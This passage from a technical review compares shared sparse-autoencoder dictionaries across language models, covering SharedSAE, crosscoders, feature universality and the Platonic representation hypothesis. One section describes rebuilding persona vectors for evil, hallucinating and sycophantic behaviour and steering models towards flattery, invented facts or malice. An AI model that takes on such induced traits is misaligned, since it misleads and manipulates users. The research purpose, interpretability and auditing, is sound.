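Much of the gap between SharedSAE and the two weakest methods, SPARC and the crosscoder, comes from Gemma. SPARC explained only 0.251 of Gemma's variance and the crosscoder 0.233. On the other three models, SPARC averaged 0.73 and the crosscoder 0.69, compared with 0.80 for SharedSAE. The crosscoder's result is weak evidence against using crosscoders for pairs of models, because here each latent had one activation shared by four models of very different scale.

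### How many models use each latent

To measure how widely the models share a latent, Ognev and colleagues let each model select latents alone and counted the number of tokens $n_m$ on which model $m$ selected the latent. The effective number of models using it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}.$$

If each of the four models selects a latent on 100 tokens, the value is $400^2/(4\times100^2)=4$. If one model selects the latent on 400 tokens and the others never do, the value is $400^2/400^2=1$. Counts of 200, 100, 100 and 0 give about 2.7.

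Two measures of this kind compare only how often the models use a latent, so unrelated latents that are equally common look shared. The measures were 3.88 and 3.90, close to the value for perfect sharing, but they still reached 3.65 and 3.43 when Ognev and colleagues shuffled the latents within each model, swapping only latents of similar frequency.

A simpler count treats a model as using a latent if the model selects that latent on at least 0.1 per cent of 100,000 tokens.

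| Models using the latent | Latents |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None above the threshold | 19,190 |

All four models use 79 per cent of the latents that pass the threshold in at least one model, but these shared latents make up only a third of the dictionary. Most of the rest are too rare to classify, and one would expect to find many of the differences between models among rare latents.

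The classification of the 1,144 latents in the "one" row is also unreliable. In an earlier count on 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to one model. On the larger sample, only 305 of these still did, while 497 were shared and 593 fell below the threshold.

Ognev and colleagues then examined the raw encoder outputs, without any selection, for the 66 one-model latents whose activations had little or no measurable correlation across models. For 41 of these latents, another model clearly responded to the same text, and for one more, another model responded weakly. The remaining 24 latents, or 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, responded in one model only.

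Gemma has 21 of those 24 latents. It is the narrowest of the four models and the one with the extreme scale, so these latents may reflect how the training handles Gemma more than what Gemma represents. The 0.07 per cent is no better an estimate of the share of features that are exclusive than the 5 per cent that Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved, because SharedSAE's loss pushes the share of exclusive latents towards zero.

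### Do the models use the latents in the same way?

The four models select many of the same latents. When each model independently selects 128 latents for the same token, all four have 59 in common on average, compared with about 3 by chance. Reconstructions from only these shared latents explain 0.725 of the variance, which is most of the 0.803 explained by all 128. Each model's own 59 strongest latents explain 0.746.

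The latents also activate with similar strength across models. Ognev and colleagues correlated each latent's activations in two models across matched tokens, and the median correlation was 0.785 when each model selected its active latents independently. The median was 0.90 under the joint vote, but sharing a selection forces many of the zeros to coincide, which can make the correlation misleading. SPARC's median was 0.937 with joint selection and 0.000 without it.

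For comparison, they paired each latent in separately trained autoencoders with its best match in another model's dictionary. The median correlation was only 0.43. The same procedure gave 0.77 for two autoencoders trained on Qwen3 from different random seeds, so some of the mismatch comes from how the dictionaries were trained. The higher figure for SharedSAE means that one set of latents can fit all four models fairly well, but each model's own best dictionary might still consist of different latents.

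The models are less alike in how they use a latent. Ognev and colleagues gave each latent an input score, for how well it detects something in the text, and an output score, for how strongly it affects what the model writes. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. They also added each latent's decoder vector to the activations and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the agreement because it doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a latent for geological strata promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

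Steering with 12 of the latents gave a similarly mixed result. At the latents' natural strength, steering raised the share of answers containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while random latents had almost no effect. The latent for geological strata worked in all four models at twice that strength. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never worked. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) likewise found that models can have similar representations without reasoning in the same way.

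The shared dictionary also adds to the doubts about linear stitching maps, such as those behind the exclusivity scores. A linear map fitted directly between two models' activations explained 0.610 of the target's variance on average, while going through an early version of the shared dictionary explained 0.726 and was better in all 12 directions. The dictionary's figure uses the size of the target model's own latent activations to set the scale, but in a smaller trial this advantage added only about 0.06.

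### Attaching new models to the frozen dictionary

Training rewards agreement, which may inflate all these figures. Ognev and colleagues tested part of this effect by removing the training term for reconstructing one model's activations from another's. The median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on this term. But latents were still selected jointly across the models, which also encourages agreement.

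A better test is to attach a model that was not used in the original training. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder, a decoder and biases for the new model. The original models' joint vote selected the latents half the time, and the new model alone selected them the other half.

| New model | Relation to the original models | Variance explained, relative to its own autoencoder |
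|---|---|---|
| Each of the four in turn | Left out of a three-model dictionary | 0.979 (average) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Further trained from Llama-3.2-1B | 1.006 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Later Qwen model with a hybrid architecture | 0.972 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | From a different developer, Tencent | 1.010 |

The reference autoencoders here are weaker than the ones behind the 96.6 per cent figure, apparently because they were trained for less time. Against the stronger ones, the four left-out models reach about 95 per cent, which is still close. Their latents correlated with those of the original models at a median of 0.785, the same as if they had been included from the start.

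Qwen3.5-2B is a harder case because three of every four of its blocks use linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention. The dictionary fitted it almost as well as the other models, but only when some training steps used Qwen alone to select latents. Without those steps, the dictionary explained 0.349 of Qwen's variance when Qwen ran alone, compared with 0.779 with them.

This test is less open to the objection because the new model can't influence what the latents respond to. If the original four had agreed only because training made the latents a compromise between them, a fifth model would probably fit badly. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the original models still guide the new encoder, and the new model gets its own decoder vectors, which training can set freely. It shows that the old latents can be read from the new model's activations and are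 enough to reconstruct most of those activations. A useful control would be to attach a network with random weights. If that also fitted well, some of the agreement would come from the text itself rather than from what the models had learned.

Some models may be harder to attach. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a common space for several model families, trained one sparse dictionary on it, and also attached OLMo after freezing the space. But they first screened nine candidates by fitting a linear map between each one and Llama-3.2-3B, then testing whether the mapped activation could identify the right passage among 4,096. For four models, it did so at least 98 per cent of the time. For the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, it did so less than 5 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues left them out.

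Ognev and colleagues did not have this problem with the smaller Gemma-3-1B. Even at half depth, where Kim and colleagues took their activations, the shared dictionary explained 92 per cent as much of the variance in Gemma's activations as Gemma's own autoencoder did. So the rejected models may have failed because a linear map was too crude for them. Trying to attach them to SharedSAE would help settle this.

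### What the unexplained part could hide

SharedSAE leaves 19.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could easily include differences between the models. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that much of an autoencoder's error consists of ordinary linear features that it has not yet learned. Features that only one model has are especially likely to be missing from SharedSAE, because learning them reduces its loss so little.

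Even the 2.8 percentage points of variance lost through sharing could include many such features. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5 per cent of the variance there. Missing it loses $0.05/10{,}000$, or 0.0005 per cent, of the total variance, so 2.8 points could cover 5,600 features of this kind. Sharing could therefore lose Qwen's party-alignment latent without visibly changing the averages.

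The average can also hide larger errors. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found autoencoders that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in a Qwen model but failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance outside a single dominant direction. SharedSAE can't be that extreme, because its overall score is much lower and Ognev and colleagues found no outlier tokens at the layers they used. But it could have a milder version of the problem. For example, if one direction held half the variance and the dictionary rebuilt it perfectly, 39 per cent of the remaining variance would be unexplained.

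The choice of text also limits the comparison. Ognev and colleagues measured everything on web pages and mostly on base models, whereas the DFC's most interesting latents concerned refusals and official positions in answers to users. The dictionary fitted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as well as the model's own autoencoder did, but an assistant has little reason to behave differently from its base model on educational web pages.

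A joint dictionary can reveal differences between models without reserved latents if its training allows for such differences. Thasarathan and colleagues found a few USAE latents that were active only in DINOv2, an image model, and responded to perspective lines and tilted views. These latents were consistent with how DINOv2 learns from different views of the same image.

Zhu and Luo (2026) tried the other option, giving each model a private dictionary, on image models in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method learns a number between 0 and 1 for each latent that divides its activation between a shared decoder and a private one for each model. The shared part explained 0.54 of the variance and both parts together explained 0.60, so the private dictionaries added little.

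The results were different when they attached CLIP, a model from outside the original group. The shared part explained about half of CLIP's variance, and adding a private decoder for CLIP raised this to 0.83. A private decoder can also capture shared features, as a DFC's reserved latents can, so the increase doesn't show that a third of CLIP is exclusive to it.

The most direct test of SharedSAE would be to add a small reserve of exclusive latents for each model and see whether the missing 2.8 points come back, but the result would have the same ambiguity. The test would also need a second copy with the same number of extra shared latents. There would be good reason to think the shared dictionary had obscured differences between the models only if the reserve recovered clearly more variance than the extra shared latents.

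## What shared latents show about universality

Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. Crosscoders seem well suited to testing it because they divide latents into shared and exclusive ones, though researchers have made this division in very different ways.

| Models compared | Exclusive latents | Shared latents | Division | Exclusive / shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
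| Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model | Decoder length almost all in one model | Similar length in both | Measured | under 1% / over 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B base and chat, L1 penalty | One decoder vector over 5 times as long as the other | All others | Measured | 6.3% / 93.7% |
| The same two models, BatchTopK | Over 5 times as long | All others | Measured | 0.2% / 99.8% |
| Mixture of experts and dense model | Over 1.67 times as long | All others | Measured, except for some tied latents | 17.9% / 82.1% |
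| Student before and after distillation, and its teacher | One model outweighs the other two combined | All others | Measured | 0–0.1% / 99.9–100% |
| Llama and Qwen; GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model (DFC) | Reserved for one model | Open to both | Imposed | 10% / 90% |
| DINOv3 and CLIP (blocks of latents) | Reserved for one model | Open to both | Imposed | 50% / 50% |
| Four base models (SharedSAE) | Only one model uses it regularly | All four use it regularly | Measured | 8% / 79% of latents in regular use |

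The researchers chose the 90 per cent in the DFC row as a setting. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFCs for Llama and Qwen, 98, 94 or 90 per cent of the latents were shared, depending only on how many were reserved for individual models. With the same setting, the figure would be the same for two identical models as for two with nothing in common.

The measured shares also depend on the method, as the two Gemma rows show. The mixture-of-experts comparison has the highest share, but also one of the loosest cut-offs.

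One could get closer to a real estimate by enlarging a DFC's reserve in steps and checking at each step how many of the reserved latents the other model lacks. If Llama had 2,000 exclusive features important enough to get their own latents, the number of confirmed latents should level off near 2,000 as the reserve kept growing. This would require checking latents individually, and the exclusivity score isn't reliable enough for that.

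### Trigger, meaning and causal role

Whether two models have the same feature depends on what has to match. The weakest requirement is a common trigger: both models respond to the same text. A common meaning also requires the two responses to represent the same thing, so that they agree on unfamiliar examples and relate to other features in the same way. A common causal role further requires that strengthening the feature changes both models' behaviour in the same way.

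Latents in two models can activate on the same text but affect the models' outputs differently. Text about persecuted activists triggers Qwen's party-alignment latent, and steering with that latent makes Qwen defend the government. Another model could have a latent that activates on the same text but makes it criticise the government. Comparing only their activations would make the two latents look like the same feature.

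A shared latent in a crosscoder has a single activation for both models, so by construction it fires on the same inputs for both. Training can also give it a decoder vector for Qwen even if Qwen has only a loosely related feature. Evidence of universality therefore has to come from something the training didn't enforce.

### Rebuilding Llama's persona vectors in Qwen

Steering is one such test, because the crosscoder's loss only rewards reconstruction. Jiralerspong and Bricken used persona vectors, which are directions that control a character trait. The method for obtaining them, from Runjin Chen and colleagues, compares a model's average activations on answers that show the trait with its average activations on answers that do not. It does not use a sparse dictionary.

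They computed vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour in Llama and rebuilt them in Qwen from shared latents. For a Llama vector $v^A$, the procedure takes the set $S$ of ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with it, and averages their Qwen decoder vectors:

$$w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v^A),\qquad v^B=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}.$$

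It then rescales $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$.

| Trait | Highest similarity | Labels among the ten latents | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture and sadism; manipulation; fraudulent schemes | Dark and nihilistic in Llama, manipulative and predatory in Qwen |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal writing; corporate or legal language; numbered lists | Invented Nobel Prize winners in both |
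| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Narcissistic first-person language; sarcasm and exaggeration; offers of help | Excessive agreement and flattery in both |

The similarities are low but far above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 118,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 to a given direction. Real activations are concentrated in some directions, which raises that baseline.

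Ten weak matches can also add up to a good one. If the ten latents for evil were equally long and perpendicular to each other, their weighted sum would have a cosine of about 0.85 with Llama's original vector. If each pair had a cosine of 0.2, which seems possible for latents on such related subjects, the sum's cosine with the vector would be about 0.51. Rebuilding the vector in Llama from the same ten latents would show how much of it they capture.

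Jiralerspong and Bricken call the result strong evidence that the DFC has aligned the two models' representations. But they describe no control with mismatched latents, and they show example answers without ratings over many prompts.

The hallucinating vector needs a control most. Nearly all of its ten latents concern style or layout, and the label closest to made-up facts describes satirical news with fictional scenarios. Pushing Qwen towards confident, official-sounding text might be enough to make it invent laureates, in which case other latents for formal writing would work just as well. Several of the evil vector's latents are about cruelty or manipulation, so almost any mixture of them might make Qwen malicious, whether or not it resembles Llama's vector. That result would still suggest that those latents have a similar causal role in both models, but only in a broad sense.

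A stricter test would be to compute an evil vector from Qwen's own answers and measure its cosine similarity to the rebuilt one. Random directions in this space have cosine similarities of around 0.02, so even a modest similarity would be meaningful if vectors for unrelated traits scored clearly lower.

The procedure could also test exclusivity, for example by rebuilding Qwen's party-alignment direction in Llama from the ten closest shared latents. If steering with the rebuilt direction made Llama defend the Chinese government, the original would hardly be exclusive to Qwen, even though the stitching map yielded no counterpart.

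### Matching dictionaries trained separately

The objection that joint training makes latents activate together applies more to some joint dictionaries than to others. In SharedSAE, for example, latents can be selected separately for each model, and Ognev and colleagues still found that most latents behaved similarly across models, though training had rewarded this agreement. Dictionaries trained separately on each model avoid the problem.

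Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made this comparison for two architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer. Mamba-130M has no attention and carries information from token to token in a running state. Both models learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent $i$, they then searched Mamba's latents for the one whose activations correlated with it best over a million tokens:

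$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\left(z_i^{\text{Pythia}},z_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right).$$

They ran the same search on a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and on new autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| Pythia's latents compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| A Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect match. Changing only the autoencoders produces a gap of 0.19, retraining the model adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02. The architecture figure may be slightly too low because Mamba has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match. Even so, architecture seems to have made little difference here.

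More than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. Wang and colleagues inspected such pairs and found that most were very simple, such as latents for a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. More complex latents typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two latents in these pairs often responded to the same theme, but most strongly to different examples of it. The evidence for universality is therefore strongest for features that almost any language model would need, while researchers comparing models usually care about more complex ones.

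Training data may matter more than architecture. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the mean best correlation was only 0.07 lower when Pythia's features were matched to Mamba's than when they were matched to those of new autoencoders trained on Pythia. In Ognev and colleagues' matching of separate dictionaries, the median was 0.34 lower across four model families than between two dictionaries of the same model. Those families differ in both training text and tokenizer. Wang and colleagues also searched every layer, while Ognev and colleagues used one layer per model, so the contrast only suggests this explanation.

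The training objective may matter as well. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared autoencoder latents from diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually restoring corrupted text. Two models with the same architecture and data but different losses had a similarity of only 0.08. Two pairs with the same type of loss but different architectures and sizes had mean similarities of 0.15 and 0.23. All three figures are low, and comparisons of directions across models of different widths depend heavily on the method used to map them into a common space.

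### Do matched latents have the same neighbours?

Correlating the activations of two latents only tests whether they activate on the same inputs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether the relations among latents in one model resemble those among their matches in the other, which is closer to a test of meaning. For example, if both models have latents for "king" and "queen", those two latents should be about as close together in one model as in the other.

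They paired latents by correlation, then dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20 per cent of the pairs remained.

They compared the decoder vectors of these pairs with two rotation-invariant measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all latents within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions and finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the models.

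Latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. A linear map can therefore align the main directions of the two sets quite well, but the distances between latents in one set only weakly match those in the other.

Latents for some subjects matched better across models than latents for others. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. Between two generations of Gemma, 21 pairs for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

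These results describe the latents that passed the filter. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7 per cent of latent pairs passed, even though the models are closely related. The main comparisons were all within model families, and every pair of models shared a tokenizer, so they provide little evidence about models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen.

### Do they have the same causal role?

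Chen and colleagues looked at this more directly by using a stitching map to move latents with known functions from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two latents that adjust the model's confidence in its predictions kept the properties this function depends on. Another latent, which switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token of the text, did the same to a head in the larger model. It also had the opposite effect there, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

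Models can also do the same job with slightly different steps. Wang and colleagues found similar circuits in Mamba and transformers for induction, in which a model recognises a sequence from earlier in the text and continues it the same way. But Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position later, when it processes the next token, a tendency transformers didn't show.

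These examples come from small models, and the stitched models all belong to one family. In SharedSAE, which covers four families, latents from different models were less similar in the words they promoted than in the text that activated them. Activating on the same text is therefore weak evidence that two latents play the same causal role.

### How much is noise from the dictionary?

Two dictionaries can contain different latents even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 between its encoder vectors and also between its decoder vectors.

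By this test, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents, and dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK dictionaries than for those trained with an L1 penalty. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched latents had accurate labels, so a latent that is easy to interpret may not reappear in another run.

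This is worrying for DFCs, which use a dictionary of the same size and a TopK rule. A DFC doesn't have to match separate dictionaries, so the noise can't create exclusive latents in quite the same way. But the random initialization may still affect which features get a latent and whether that latent is reserved or shared. This could explain why most of the political latents appeared in only some of the runs.

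Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their runs by reading labels, but comparing decoder vectors would be a sharper test. Llama's coordinates are the same in every run, so one can measure the angle between a Llama-only latent's vector in one run and every latent's Llama vector in another. If most Llama-only latents matched shared latents in the other run, their exclusivity would be largely noise, whereas matches with other Llama-only latents would show that the partition is stable across runs.

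In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer the objection. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

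The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less.

Unstable latents also covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. A dictionary can fail to reproduce individual latents while reproducing the space they span, as a small example shows. Suppose one dictionary has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along

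$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets of latents span the whole space, but none of the latents match because the highest cosine between the two sets is $2/3$, which is below the threshold.

The same could happen between models, so it would be fairer to test whether a group of Llama's latents predicts the activity of Qwen's Hong Kong latent than to look for a single matching latent in Llama.

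The reply is more convincing for the dictionary as a whole than for the latents that matter in an audit. GPT-2 is a small model, these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in larger dictionaries. A rare latent can matter in an audit even if it explains little variance.

Unstable latents in GPT-2 often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases and broader categories of meaning. The political latents resemble the stable ones in this respect, which is a little encouraging, but several of them still appeared in some runs and not in others.

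### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A broader form of universality concerns whole representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Their evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair $i$, a vision model finds the $k$ most similar images, $N_k^A(i)$, and a language model finds the $k$ most similar captions, $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the overlap:

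$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=10$, better language models had higher average scores.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images. For one pair of models, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because it is the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when $k$ was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

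Koepke and colleagues also discuss a result by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected similarity scores for the level expected by chance. After the correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but agreement among nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues think this remaining agreement again reflects broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,000 is still a coarse test.

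Other work defends parts of the hypothesis. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. The theorem applies to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) trained on paired observations of the same scene. It doesn't cover Llama and Qwen, which learn by predicting the next token in different text collections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that simple linear maps can align very different models, but rejects the Platonic explanation as metaphysically implausible.

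*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) criticises reporting only the highest similarity between two models across all pairs of layers, because this hides where in the models the similarity arises. Crosscoders have a related limitation. Most compare one layer of each model, so they can miss a feature that the two models represent at different depths.

Koepke and colleagues' criticism bears only indirectly on pairs of language models, because agreement between models that handled the same kind of data remained stable as the collection grew. But agreement between latents can be similarly coarse. Suppose two models each have a latent for Chinese politics, and both latents are active on the same 1 per cent of tokens. On those tokens, each latent's strength varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, independently of the other's. The correlation over all tokens would still be about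 0.92, because both latents are inactive on the other 99 per cent. The correlation over only the tokens where the latents are active would be zero.
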